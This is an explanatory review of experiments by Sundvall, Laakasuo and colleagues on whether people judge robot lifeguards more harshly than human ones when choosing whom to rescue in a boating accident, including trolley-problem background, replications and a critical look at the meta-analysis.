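# Michael Laakasuo's research on how people judge robots in rescue dilemmas

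## The question and the boating accident scenario

Michael Laakasuo, who works in cognitive science at the University of Helsinki, leads a research group that studies how people judge the moral decisions of robots. Some of this research uses a short story about a boating accident. On a cold autumn day, two drunken people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into the water and drift some distance apart. A lifeguard, human in some versions and a robot in others, sees the crash and has time to reach either the fisherman or the two motorboaters.

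When the motorboaters had caused the accident, people generally judged a robot more harshly than a human for saving them and leaving the fisherman. When no victim was more to blame than another, people judged the robot more harshly for saving one person instead of two.

These findings come from *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), published in the European Journal of Social Psychology. The paper reports seven experiments with about 3,750 participants in total, and a public web survey with about 19,000. Jukka Sundvall is the first author, and Laakasuo conceived and led the research. Their co-authors worked at the universities of Helsinki and Turku in Finland, the University of Granada in Spain, and Charles University and the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague.

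Humans still control most rescue robots, so the robot lifeguard in the story is a future possibility. But the choice it faces is realistic enough. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, give the example of a robot at a damaged nuclear plant. Radiation restricts how long it can operate, and it can carry only a limited load, so it may have to choose which injured workers to bring out first. Someone has to set these priorities in advance, and the public will have opinions about them.

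In the boat story, saving the motorboaters saves more lives. Psychologists call this the utilitarian choice, after the ethical theory that ranks actions by their total results. Sundvall and colleagues use the word only as shorthand, since a participant who would rather save two people than one need not be a utilitarian about anything else. Saving the fisherman favours the person who did nothing wrong. The motorboaters are culpable, meaning responsible for the accident, because they were steering a boat while drunk. Sundvall and colleagues use the term "folk justice" for the ordinary view that innocent people should come before those who caused the accident. People could hold this view because they want to protect the innocent or because they want the guilty to get what they deserve. Both motives favour the fisherman here, so the story cannot distinguish between them, and the researchers chose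 a label that covers both.

### What the trolley experiments found

Most earlier work on this subject used some version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Diverting it is the utilitarian choice. Researchers usually call refusing to divert it the deontological choice, after ethical theories in which some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they produce the better result.

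Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, were the first to compare how people judge humans and robots in such a case, with 316 participants in two online experiments. In their scenario, a repairman or an advanced repair robot is checking the rail system in a coal mine and notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on course, it will hit a wall and all four will die. If the agent switches it onto a side rail, the four will live, but the train will kill a single miner working there.

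Participants more strongly expected the robot than the human to sacrifice the one miner. Later authors describe the blame results slightly differently. Komatsu and colleagues report that people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to make the sacrifice. Sundvall and colleagues emphasize that participants blamed the human more for sacrificing the miner than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot about equally either way. Both descriptions show a human–robot asymmetry, meaning that people judge the same decision differently when a robot rather than a human makes it.

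A year later, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), by Malle and Scheutz with Jodi Forlizzi and John Voiklis, reported a sharper asymmetry in three further studies. People blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and humans more for action than for inaction. The first study added drawings, showing its 633 participants a stationary AI system, a mechanical-looking robot, a human-shaped robot or a human. Only the mechanical-looking robot produced the asymmetry. Earlier studies in the same laboratory had shown that wording mattered too. The effect could disappear when the text emphasised the potential victims more, for example with the phrase "direct the train toward the single miner" in place of a neutral phrase about switching tracks. The effect does not look like a settled public attitude to robots in general, since a drawing or a few words can remove it. The influence of appearance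 is also one reason why some of the boat stories specify whether the robot is a human-shaped android or a floating drone with no human shape.

All of those participants were American, and Komatsu and colleagues wanted to know whether Japanese participants would answer differently. They distinguished norm judgments from blame judgments. A norm judgment is about what an agent may or should do, and people can make it before anything has happened, while a blame judgment is about how much fault the agent bears for what it did. The researchers expected culture to shape norms more than blame. In their first experiment, Japanese participants read a translated version of the mine story, and 503 remained for analysis. The second experiment tested people in both countries at the same time. People in the two countries applied somewhat different norms to robots, but showed similar patterns of greater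 blame for robots that failed to intervene.

A minority of participants would not judge the robot morally, saying that it was only a machine or that its designers were to blame. In the first Japanese experiment, 39 of the 240 people who read about a robot (16.3%) responded this way, compared with an average of 32% across three earlier American studies. Blame scores for robots therefore describe an imaginary robot that some participants do not accept as a moral agent.

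Robots that only give advice attract similar blame. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants blamed a robot that recommended inaction more than a human who gave the same advice, with average scores of 5.26 and 3.39. When the advice was to act, the scores were 4.16 and 3.30, and the evidence for a difference was inconclusive.

In 2025 Malle and six co-authors, among them Komatsu and Scheutz, returned to the question in the journal Cognition with *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, pairs it with a paper by Laakasuo's group on euthanasia decisions. Together the two papers contain more than 20 studies of when people judge humans and machines differently. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*,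 report that across the Malle paper's thirteen studies, people held humans and robots to similar norms in trolley-style dilemmas, with the distinctive difference that they blamed humans less than robots for choosing inaction. This considerably revises the claim in the 2015 paper's subtitle that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots.

Chen and Xie also found that people apply similar norms to robots and humans. In their experiment, 1,002 American adults each read one of four versions of the mine story. Diverting the train was judged permissible by 71.1% of those who read about a repairman and by the same share of those who read about a robot. Slightly more people thought the robot should divert it than thought the repairman should (78.7% against 73.1%), but the gap could easily have arisen by chance. When the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot,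 61.8% thought diverting the train was permissible, which again suggests that judgments depend heavily on how the robot is described. Chen and Xie did not ask about blame, so their experiment did not test the asymmetry over inaction.

### Why the lifeguard has no option to do nothing

In a trolley dilemma, the utilitarian option is to act, and the alternative is to do nothing. A participant who blames the robot for leaving the switch alone may think robots ought to save the larger number, or may only think that a robot ought to do something in an emergency. The questionnaire answer is the same in both cases, so researchers can mistake a dislike of robots doing nothing for a preference for utilitarian robots.

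This is a recurring criticism of trolley research, and Sundvall and colleagues argue that it is a particular problem when studies compare robots with humans. People may tolerate inaction from a human because they can easily imagine why someone might hesitate, but a robot that does nothing may make them wonder why anyone gave it the job.

The thirteen studies from 2025, published after the boat research, suggest that this worry is well founded. If people hold humans and robots to similar norms about sacrifice, and differ mainly in how they blame them for inaction, then much of the supposed demand for utilitarian robots may have been disapproval of robots that do nothing. Komatsu and colleagues had already declined to treat answers to trolley problems as evidence that people prefer one ethical theory over another, noting that recent work had undermined that reading.

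The boat story removes the ambiguity because the lifeguard acts in both endings. It saves one party and leaves the other in the water, so a dislike of idle robots gives participants no reason to prefer one ending. If approval differs between the endings, the difference has to come from who was saved.

The lifeguard harms nobody, so the findings concern whom to rescue and do not carry over directly to cases where a machine must injure one person to save others. The story also departs from the trolley problem in two ways, by removing the option of inaction and by including victims who differ in culpability. If people answer differently from the participants in the mine studies, the basic story alone cannot show which change is responsible. It also cannot show how many culpable people it takes to outweigh one innocent person, because it tests only a choice between one innocent person and two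 culpable ones. Some of the later experiments therefore change how many people are in each boat and who is at fault.

### Objecting to the robot and objecting to its decision

Some people do not want machines to make moral decisions. The best-known evidence is Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). In their first study, 242 people from the United States and Canada read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half read that an autonomous computer program would. Participants rated how permissible this was on a 5-point scale, giving the human driver an average of 4.33 and the program 2.80.

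That is a very large difference. Psychologists often express such gaps as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average). By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, and here it was 1.60. The aversion extended to medical, legal and military decisions in the other eight studies, and it persisted when Bigman and Gray told participants that the machine's decision had turned out well. Similarly, participants in the trolley experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* seemed to care less about which choice the agent made than about whether the agent was a human or an AI.

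A general aversion of this kind should lower a robot's ratings whatever it does. The boat experiments test more specifically whether a robot's ratings depend on its decision in a different way from a human's. In an invented example, people rate a human lifeguard 5 out of 7 for saving the fisherman and 4 for saving the motorboaters. If the robot gets 4 and 3, people like it less overall but see the same moral gap between the two rescues. If the robot gets 5 and 3, they approve of it as much as the human when it saves the fisherman, but less than the human when it saves the motorboaters.

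Statisticians call the pattern in the second case an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (who is rescued) depends on another (who does the rescuing). An overall difference between human and robot, averaged over both endings, is a main effect. Data can contain both, and Sundvall and colleagues test for each separately. The claim that people hold robots to a different standard depends on the interaction.

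### How the experiments measure approval

The boat story is a vignette, a short written scenario that participants read and then judge. Each participant reads only one randomly assigned version, so people cannot compare the robot with the human and adjust their answers to look consistent. The simplest design has four versions, which combine two kinds of lifeguard, robot or human, with two possible rescues.

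Participants then rate how far they agree, from 1 to 7, with five statements about the decision: that it is morally acceptable, that it is morally wrong, that it is unethical, that people should not consider it morally right, and that it is irresponsible. The researchers reverse the scores on the four negative statements, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all five to get a moral approval score. In the first study, answers to the five statements were consistent enough to treat as one scale (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.86).

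Approval differs from blame, which Malle and his co-authors measured with a separate question. Someone can think a decision wrong and still blame the agent very little for it. Sundvall and colleagues mention this difference as one possible reason why studies of human-looking robots have disagreed. It is also a reason to be cautious when a result from the boating scenario seems to contradict one from a trolley dilemma.

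A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true difference, and a narrower range means a more precise estimate.

A nonsignificant result does not prove that two groups judge alike, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The first boat experiment had 216 participants and only a 28% chance of detecting a small main effect. The last three experiments each had between 811 and 915 participants and at least a 97% chance of detecting one.

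## Controlled experiments with human and robot lifeguards

### Study 1: the original comparison

The first experiment was partly a trial run to see whether the boat story worked and to choose a way of measuring approval. In 2017, Sundvall and colleagues recruited 216 Finnish-speaking adults through student mailing lists at the University of Helsinki, offering them a chance to win movie vouchers. Most were women, and the average age was 27.

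The study used the four basic versions of the story. Participants who read about the robot gave it 1.01 points more approval when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the motorboaters (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.46, d = 0.60). For the human lifeguard, the 0.31-point gap was not significant (−0.18 to 0.80). People seemed willing to let a human save either party, but they wanted the robot to save the innocent man. The trolley experiments had suggested the opposite about robots.

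The interaction between lifeguard and decision was barely significant (p = .041) and small. Its partial eta squared was 0.020, which means that it accounted for about 2% of the variation in approval that the other factors left unexplained. The researchers picked their five approval statements from a list of 15, partly by checking which answers correlated. The borderline result would be more convincing if they had fixed the measure in advance.

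### Studies 2a and 2b: the robot's body and mind

The story in Study 1 did not describe the robot, so some participants may have pictured a walking humanoid and others a machine with a propeller. Study 2a included a description. The researchers set up a table in the foyer of a large Helsinki library, with a sign inviting people to take part in psychological research. Volunteers answered on laptops in a nearby room, wearing headphones that played pink noise to mask distractions. Of 213 people, 186 passed the attention checks and remained in the analysis.

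Each participant read about one of three lifeguards: a human, an android or a floating drone. In the story, the android had a human-like capacity for independent thought, while the drone only followed its programming. The researchers deliberately made the two robots differ in both body and mind because they did not yet know which would matter and wanted one robot that was clearly human-like and one that clearly was not.

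Participants rated the android lower than the other two lifeguards combined only when it saved the culpable pair, by 0.72 points (−1.28 to −0.16, d = −0.37). When it saved the fisherman, they rated it 0.27 points higher than the others, but the difference was not significant. The comparison groups the human with the simple drone, so it concerns human-like robots more than robots in general.

In Study 2b, the researchers tested whether the android's shape or its independent thinking had bothered people. They returned to the library, recruited 266 people and swapped the descriptions, so that the drone could think for itself and the android only followed its programming.

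This time, participants approved of both robots less when they saved the motorboaters than when they saved the fisherman, by 1.36 points for the android (d = 0.61) and 0.99 points for the drone (d = 0.46). Approval of the human did not differ significantly between the two decisions. When the lifeguard saved the motorboaters, participants also rated the drone 0.53 points lower than the human (p = .044).

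The android lost approval even when it could not think for itself, which suggests that a human-like body may be enough to lower approval. The drone lost approval once it could think for itself, so a human-like mind may be enough too. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that both body and mind may affect approval.

The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. Neither experiment included all four combinations of body and mind, so the conclusion depends on comparing robots across two separate samples. Study 2a had only about 31 people per version, so it could easily have missed a moderate penalty for the simple drone. The two studies better support the basic result from Study 1, since the interaction between lifeguard and decision was again significant in both (p = .042 and p = .038).

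### Study 2c: wealth, and one victim on each side

The story may also have accidentally made the fisherman seem like an underdog. Motorboat owners tend to have money, and participants may have resented a robot that saved the rich. In Study 2c the researchers changed one word to describe the motorboater as having either high or low status, social class and income.

They also reduced the number of motorboaters from two to one. Each rescue now saved one life, so participants no longer had to weigh a preference for the fisherman against a preference for saving more people. The final sample was 446 native English speakers, mostly British, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

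Who was at fault mattered far more than anything else. Whether the lifeguard saved the fisherman or the drunk motorboater accounted for about 46% of the variation in approval. By the same measure, the interaction in Study 1 accounted for 2%. The motorboater's wealth had a small effect. When he seemed rich, participants approved of saving the fisherman 0.43 points more and of saving the motorboater 0.28 points less, though only the first difference was significant. They preferred to save the fisherman whether the motorboater was rich or poor, so resentment of wealth cannot explain the earlier results.

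But the human–robot asymmetry did not appear. Participants' ratings of the human and robot lifeguards did not differ significantly overall (p = .797), and the interaction between lifeguard and decision was not significant either (p = .329). The closest result to an asymmetry was that participants rated the robots 0.47 points lower than the human for saving the motorboater when he was rich, but this just missed significance (p = .053).

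Sundvall and colleagues suggest that the study may have had too little statistical power, because it divided its participants among twelve versions of the story. Alternatively, they suggest, the choice may have been too easy. With one life on each side, there is little reason to save the guilty person, and people may judge an obvious case the same way whether a human or a robot makes the decision.

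### Why the early studies cannot separate innocence from number

In Studies 1, 2a and 2b, the innocent party was always one person and the culpable party two. Saving the motorboaters therefore meant saving more people and also saving the people who caused the crash.

A participant might rate the robot lower for saving the two people who had been drinking because the participant believes robots have a special duty to protect the innocent. Or the participant might dislike a machine weighing two lives against one, and would object even if nobody had been drinking. Both attitudes lead to the same low rating, but they have different implications for programming a rescue robot. The first calls for a robot that considers fault, and the second for one that doesn't decide by comparing the number of lives.

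Study 2c does not settle this. It removed the difference in numbers, but the human–robot asymmetry also disappeared, so there was no asymmetry left to explain. The researchers needed a design in which the innocent party was sometimes the larger one.

### Study 4a: either boat can be at fault

After a public web survey that asked only about robots, the group designed Study 4a to compare human and robot lifeguards. In half the stories, the two motorboaters were drunk and caused the crash, as before, while in the other half the fisherman was drunk and the motorboaters were innocent. Saving either the motorboaters or the fisherman in each version gives four possible rescues, which satisfy different norms.

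| Who the lifeguard saves | Who the lifeguard leaves | Norm satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Two innocent motorboaters | One culpable fisherman | Both innocence and number |
| One innocent fisherman | Two culpable motorboaters | Innocence only |
| Two culpable motorboaters | One innocent fisherman | Number only |
| One culpable fisherman | Two innocent motorboaters | Neither |

Studies 1, 2a and 2b had tested only the two middle rows. If people simply disliked robots that save the larger number, they should judge the robot harshly in the first and third rows. If they held robots to a stricter rule about innocence, they should judge it harshly in the last two rows.

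The researchers preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific and kept 912, all fluent English speakers from six English-speaking countries. Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on the story and answer questions about it before continuing. The researchers also removed anyone who claimed to make both their own clothes and shoes, assuming that such people were clicking without reading.

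The only robot this time was a human-like android, because androids had produced the most consistent results in the earlier studies. Each participant now rated both possible rescues, in random order, but still read about only one kind of lifeguard. The researchers also replaced the five-statement approval score with single questions. Their main analyses used two of these, on how acceptable and how morally wrong the decision was.

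On average, participants rated saving the culpable party 2.32 points less acceptable than saving the innocent party, a large difference on a 7-point scale. They made this distinction for human lifeguards too, so they no longer seemed willing to let a human choose which party to save.

Participants judged the robot more harshly than the human when it broke both norms by saving one culpable fisherman and leaving two innocent people. They rated the robot's decision 0.69 points less acceptable (−0.94 to −0.43, d = −0.25) and 0.64 points more wrong.

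When the robot saved two culpable motorboaters and left the innocent fisherman, the difference was 0.06 points and not significant (−0.31 to 0.20). For wrongness, it was 0.00. The same choice had lowered approval of the robot in Study 1, but that result did not replicate in this larger, preregistered study. Low power does not explain this well, because the confidence interval makes a penalty of more than about a third of a point unlikely. In Study 2b, the corresponding penalty for the drone was 0.53 points, although the measures are not identical.

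The failure has several possible explanations. The participants in the first three experiments were in Finland, while those in Study 4a were English speakers recruited online. Study 4a also used different questions and showed each participant both endings. Seeing both may have encouraged participants to apply one rule to whichever lifeguard they had read about. We cannot determine from the study which of these changes mattered, and a later Czech replication had a different result for this rescue.

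Some accounts of the research do not mention the problem. The University of Helsinki's summary for the public, *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, reports as a general finding that people condemned robots more harshly than humans for saving the two people who caused the accident. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), a later paper from Laakasuo's group, likewise says that people let human lifeguards choose freely but deny robots the option of saving the most lives. This description fits Study 1 but not Study 4a.

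Study 4a also gives little support to the idea that people want robots to care less about numbers. The last two rows of the table both involve saving someone guilty, and the robot was judged more harshly than the human only when it saved one guilty person instead of two. Sundvall and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants considered only innocence when judging the human, but both innocence and number when judging the robot.

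The evidence that people are stricter with robots about innocence was less consistent. If they are stricter, the robot penalty should be larger for saving the culpable party than for saving the innocent party, whichever boat the culpable party was in. This difference was significant for acceptability (p = .022) but not for wrongness (p = .110). A similar test for saving one person instead of two was significant on both measures (p = .006 and p = .011). According to the researchers, these effects came from the single option that broke both norms, so they are hardly independent evidence for two standards.

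The result also weakens one of the explanations for Study 2c. Saving one guilty person instead of two innocent people is about as obvious a mistake as the boat story allows, but people judged it differently depending on whether a human or a robot made it.

### Study 5: nobody is more to blame

In Study 5, the lifeguard again had to choose between saving one person and saving two, but the researchers removed the difference in innocence. In one version, everyone was drunk, and both boats went out of control and collided. In the other, everyone was sober and steering responsibly until strong waves pushed the boats together. The study was preregistered and otherwise used the same method as Study 4a, with 915 participants remaining after exclusions.

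Participants now preferred the lifeguard to save two people, whether it was a human or an android. They rated an android's decision to save only one person 0.49 points less acceptable than the same decision by a human (−0.67 to −0.31, d = 0.26) and 0.53 points more wrong. When the lifeguard saved two people, ratings of the android and the human did not differ significantly in acceptability (0.05 points) or wrongness (0.07 points). The researchers found no sign that the pattern depended on whether everyone was drunk or everyone was sober.

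The robot lost approval for saving fewer people, which is the clearest evidence against the idea that people want robots to be less utilitarian. This result agrees with what the trolley researchers originally believed about robots and, unlike the trolley results, cannot be explained by a dislike of idle robots.

Participants objected most when the android saved one innocent person over two other innocent people. The researchers had expected the strongest objections when all three were equally guilty. Participants rated the choice among innocent people 0.25 points less acceptable (p = .049) and 0.37 points more wrong (p = .007) than the equivalent choice among drunk boaters. They may have been thinking about who was left in the water, since the deaths of two innocent people seem worse than the deaths of two guilty ones. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the acceptability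 result only just reached significance.

The results of Study 5 also hint at why people favour the innocent. Participants preferred the lifeguard to save two drunk boaters and leave one, although they could have preferred the reverse if they mainly wanted guilty people to suffer the consequences. Sundvall and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that participants wanted to protect the innocent more than to punish wrongdoers. The test is only indirect, because someone could believe that guilty people deserve to be rescued last and still want as few of them as possible to drown.

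### The norm that stands out

Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot's decision more harshly than a human's mainly when it breaks the moral norm that stands out most in the situation. When the robot follows that norm, people judge it about the same as a human or slightly worse.

Most of the results fit this explanation. In Studies 1, 2a and 2b, the drunk driving made innocence stand out, and the robot lost approval for saving the people at fault. In Study 5, nobody was more innocent than anyone else, so the number of lives stood out, and the robot lost approval for saving fewer. In Study 4a, people penalized the robot for the choice that broke both norms. People mostly wanted the same things from both lifeguards, and the difference between lifeguards was modest compared with the difference between decisions. In Study 4a, the robot's largest penalty was 0.69 points, less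 than a third of the average penalty for saving the culpable party.

Two results fit less well. In Study 2c, innocence was the only norm at stake, and people judged the robots and the human about equally for ignoring it. In Study 4a, the android saved two drunk motorboaters instead of an innocent man. This broke the norm that participants cared about most, but the android received no extra penalty.

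The explanation is also somewhat circular. The researchers inferred which norm stood out to participants, rather than measuring it separately, and they based this partly on the story and partly on the same ratings that the norm is supposed to explain. In Study 5, they wrongly predicted which choice people would judge worst, which shows how hard it can be to tell in advance what people will object to most.

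## The public survey, the Czech replication and the pooled results

### Study 3: an open survey in Finland

Sundvall and colleagues developed the designs of Studies 4a and 5 from a public survey. In April 2020, they worked with Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, to put a questionnaire about robots and artificial intelligence on its website. The questionnaire was in Finnish, and anyone could answer it and skip any question. By January 2021, when the researchers copied the public results, each question about the boating accident had about 19,000 answers.

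Respondents read the original story about two drunken motorboaters and a robot lifeguard, but without an ending. On a scale from 1 to 7, they separately rated how acceptable it would be for the robot to save the fisherman and to save the motorboaters. They then answered the same questions about a version in which the motorboaters had behaved responsibly and a motor malfunction caused the crash.

When the motorboaters were drunk, respondents rated saving the fisherman 6.32 on average and saving the motorboaters 2.94, a very large difference (d = 1.89). Most respondents (72.5%) gave saving the fisherman the highest possible rating. They were more divided about saving the motorboaters, with 36.8% choosing the lowest rating and 12.8% the highest.

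When nobody was at fault, the averages were 4.93 for saving the fisherman and 5.10 for saving the motorboaters. The difference is statistically significant, but with this many answers almost any difference would be. The effect size, d = 0.09, is less than half of what psychologists usually call small.

Study 5 later found a clearer preference for saving two people when nobody was more to blame. The fixed order of the survey questions may explain some of the difference. Everyone had just rated the drunken version, which Sundvall and colleagues suspect weakened the preference for saving the larger number. Respondents may also have partly blamed the motorboaters for the malfunction. The fisherman was in a rowboat, so the faulty motor was presumably theirs, and respondents could wonder whether they had maintained it. In Study 5, strong waves caused the accident, which leaves less room for that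 suspicion.

The survey also had no human lifeguard, so although respondents wanted a robot to save the innocent man, they might have wanted the same from a human. Sundvall and colleagues overlooked this in an early version of their abstract. They wrote that robots were expected, "relative to human lifeguards", to save innocent lives, and then claimed that the survey replicated the finding. They were more careful in the published abstract, which mentions only how people judged the robot's two possible decisions.

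The survey also cannot replace an experiment on culpability. The researchers did not randomly assign respondents to the drunken or the blameless version, so answers to the first could influence answers to the second. The respondents chose to fill in a questionnaire about the morality of robots, and they may differ from other Finns. Although the sample of 19,000 makes the averages precise, its size does not make the respondents representative.

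Yle published only the total number of people who chose each rating, so the researchers could not tell how any one person had answered all four questions. They analysed the answers as if they came from separate groups of people. As a check, they also paired the answers at random 100,000 times for each comparison and reached similar conclusions.

In the published abstract, Sundvall and colleagues refer to "eight experiments (total N = 3752)". They count the survey as the eighth experiment, but the total includes only the participants in the seven actual experiments.

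### Study 4b: the same choices in Czech

Study 4b repeated Study 4a in the Czech Republic. The researchers recruited 958 people through Pokusní králíci, a website for unpaid research volunteers, and kept 811 after exclusions. They had planned for 940 but went ahead with fewer because Study 4a had produced large effects. They translated the materials into Czech and moved the accident from the sea to a lake, since the country has no coast.

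The table compares acceptability ratings in the two studies. Negative numbers mean lower ratings.

| Comparison | English-language sample (Study 4a) | Czech sample (Study 4b) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the culpable party instead of the innocent party, averaged over both lifeguards | −2.32 | −1.63 |
| Robot instead of human saves one culpable person and leaves two innocent people | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Robot instead of human saves two culpable people and leaves one innocent person | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.40 |

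The penalty for the worst choice replicated almost exactly. Czech participants also thought this choice 0.83 points more wrong when the robot made it.

The last row describes the choice in the original boat story, where the robot saves two drunken motorboaters and leaves the fisherman. Czech participants rated this choice 0.40 points less acceptable for the robot than for the human (95% confidence interval −0.68 to −0.12) and 0.37 points more wrong.

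Sundvall and colleagues acknowledge the deviation but consider the two studies broadly consistent, because the Czech penalty for saving two culpable people was only about half the penalty for saving one. The penalties do fall in the same order in both studies. But the research began by asking whether people object more when a robot saves the two drunks than when a human does, and one large study suggests that they do while the other found no evidence of this. Some of the disagreement could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. The average of the two estimates, weighted toward the more precise one, is a penalty of about 0.2 points, which is small on a 7-point scale.

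The Czech replication, Study 4b, also differs from Study 4a in which norm seems to matter most for the human–robot asymmetry. In Study 4a, the robot penalty was reliably larger for saving one person than for saving two, but the evidence that it was larger for saving the culpable party than the innocent one was mixed. In Study 4b, the penalty was significantly larger for saving the culpable party on both acceptability (p = .003) and wrongness (p < .001), but the effect of numbers was significant only for acceptability (p = .030), not for wrongness (p = .291). Together, the studies suggest that people may be stricter with robots about both saving more people and saving the innocent, but neither sample shows both effects convincingly.

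Czech participants cared less about innocence overall. The gap between saving the culpable and saving the innocent was 1.63 points, compared with 2.32 in the English-language sample, and the confidence intervals do not come close to overlapping. The difference may not be cultural, since the Czech participants were unpaid volunteers and the English speakers were paid, and the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

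### Combining the experiments

Sundvall and colleagues also combined their experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They measured the difference between robots and humans with Hedges' g, a version of d that corrects for a slight exaggeration in small samples. They treated androids and drones as one group and left out the Yle survey because it had no human lifeguard.

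Overall, people rated robots' decisions slightly lower than humans' (g = −0.17). The size of the difference depended on the decision.

| Lifeguard's decision | Robot compared with human (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the culpable party | −0.29 | −0.37 to −0.21 |
| Saving the innocent party | −0.06 | −0.14 to 0.02 |
| Saving one person | −0.24 | −0.31 to −0.17 |
| Saving two people | −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.04 |

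People rated robot lifeguards lower than human ones for saving the culpable, but there was no detectable difference when the lifeguard saved the innocent. The gap between robots and humans was also about twice as large for saving one person as for saving two. Both contrasts were statistically significant, though the second was weaker (p = .019). The results were similar when the researchers removed Studies 1, 2a and 2b, in which the culpable always outnumbered the innocent.

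The pooled figure of −0.29 is the best support for the idea that robots lose more approval than humans when they break a moral norm, but it does not resolve the disagreement between Studies 4a and 4b. It comes from the experiments in which one party was culpable and the other innocent, and it includes the cases where the lifeguard saved one drunk fisherman and left two innocent people. Those cases produced the largest penalties in both studies, so the average cannot show that people object more to a robot than to a human for saving two culpable people over one innocent person.

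The researchers also estimated how much weight people gave to innocence and to number, separately for robot and human lifeguards. Innocence had a weight of 1.46 for robots and 1.15 for humans. Number had a weight of 0.93 for robots and 0.78 for humans, a difference that was not significant. The researchers rescaled the data for this analysis, so these weights can be compared with one another but not with the values of g in the table.

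The evidence that innocence matters more for robots depends on the statistical model. The main analysis used a fixed-effects model, which assumes that all the experiments measure the same underlying effect once the lifeguard and the norm are taken into account. In that model, the difference between 1.46 and 1.15 was significant. The researchers also tried a mixed-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between experiments. The estimates were similar, but the difference was not significant.

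The mixed-effects assumption seems more realistic here. The experiments used different languages, robots and questions, and preferences for innocence differed clearly between Studies 4a and 4b even though their designs were nearly identical. Sundvall and colleagues say they chose fixed effects because they had few studies and mainly wanted to estimate the effect in their own data, without generalising to a wider population. That is a reasonable aim, but it limits what we can conclude about people in general from the significant result.

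The paper's title, *Innocence over utilitarianism*, fits the finding that people put innocence ahead of number, at least when choosing between one life and two, for both human and robot lifeguards. Its subtitle, about "heightened moral standards for robots", fits the finding that people judged robots somewhat more harshly for breaking norms. Together, the title and subtitle could imply that people want robots, more than humans, to put innocence before number. The evidence for that stronger claim is fragile, because it depends on a difference that disappears under a reasonable alternative model.

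### How cross-cultural the evidence is

Of the 3,752 experimental participants, 668 took part in Finnish, 811 in Czech and 2,273 in English. The English-language studies were open to people from the United Kingdom, Ireland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but most participants were British (84% in Study 2c, 67% in Study 4a and 72% in Study 5). In every experiment, more than half of the participants had some university education.

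Sundvall and colleagues argue that using several populations makes their findings more robust. Using them does show that the preference for saving the innocent is not limited to students in Helsinki. But the method usually changed along with the country, as it did between the Finnish experiments and Study 4a, so any apparent difference between Finns and Britons could be due to the questionnaire.

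Only Studies 4a and 4b used nearly the same method in two languages, and both samples were predominantly European. They cannot show how people in countries such as India or Nigeria would judge the lifeguard. Views about drunkenness, fault and robots could all affect those judgments. Komatsu and colleagues compared responses to a trolley dilemma in the US and Japan, but no one has made a similar comparison with the boat story.

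No other team appears to have published a replication of the boat experiments, and nobody seems to have repeated them on another continent. Other researchers compare how people judge humans and machines, but the experiments in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, for example, used trolley-type dilemmas. Sundvall and colleagues have made their story, data and analysis scripts public, so a replication would not be especially difficult.

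### How later summaries describe the finding

The University of Helsinki's press summary correctly reports the main result, that people cared more about innocence than about the number of lives saved, whether the rescuer was a human or a robot. It also correctly distinguishes the 3,752 participants from the survey's 19,000 respondents.

The summary's second finding, that people condemn a robot more than a human for saving the two culpable people, fits the Czech replication but not Study 4a. The summary also omits that people judged robots more harshly than humans in Study 5, so a reader could easily conclude that people are stricter with robots only when innocence is at issue.

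Laakasuo's claim in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* that people let human lifeguards choose freely has less support in the data. It is based on nonsignificant differences in the small early experiments. The pooled analysis suggests the opposite, since innocence had a weight of 1.15 even when the lifeguard was human.

Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues repeated the simplified version in 2025. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, they described saving the culpable pair as less permissible for a robot but "palatable" for a human. They did not mention the exception in Study 4a either.

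Sundvall and colleagues may have encouraged this reading when they wrote, in discussing the original paper's limitations, that the later, larger studies matched the earlier ones. The studies do share the broad pattern, in which robots lose more approval for decisions that people dislike, but they don't agree on the specific choice that the later summaries describe. Those summaries are closest to Study 1, the small trial run. Studies 4a and 4b, which had 1,723 participants between them, produced conflicting results about the robot.

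## Why robots are judged more harshly, and what follows for design

### The suggested causes

Sundvall and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might object more to a bad decision from a robot than from a human. They call these reasons speculative, and their experiments did not test any of them directly.

People may expect robots to be more rational than humans, and so be less forgiving when a robot chooses badly. They may also feel less empathy for a robot. Choosing who drowns would be agonising for a human lifeguard, and participants who imagine that may excuse the choice. A human lifeguard could also drown during the rescue, whereas a robot seems to risk nothing. The usual argument for using a robot is that it will get better results than a person, so a bad result makes people wonder why anyone used one. In the University of Helsinki summary, Sundvall adds that people may see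 a human's poor decision as an understandable incident but a robot's as a programming error.

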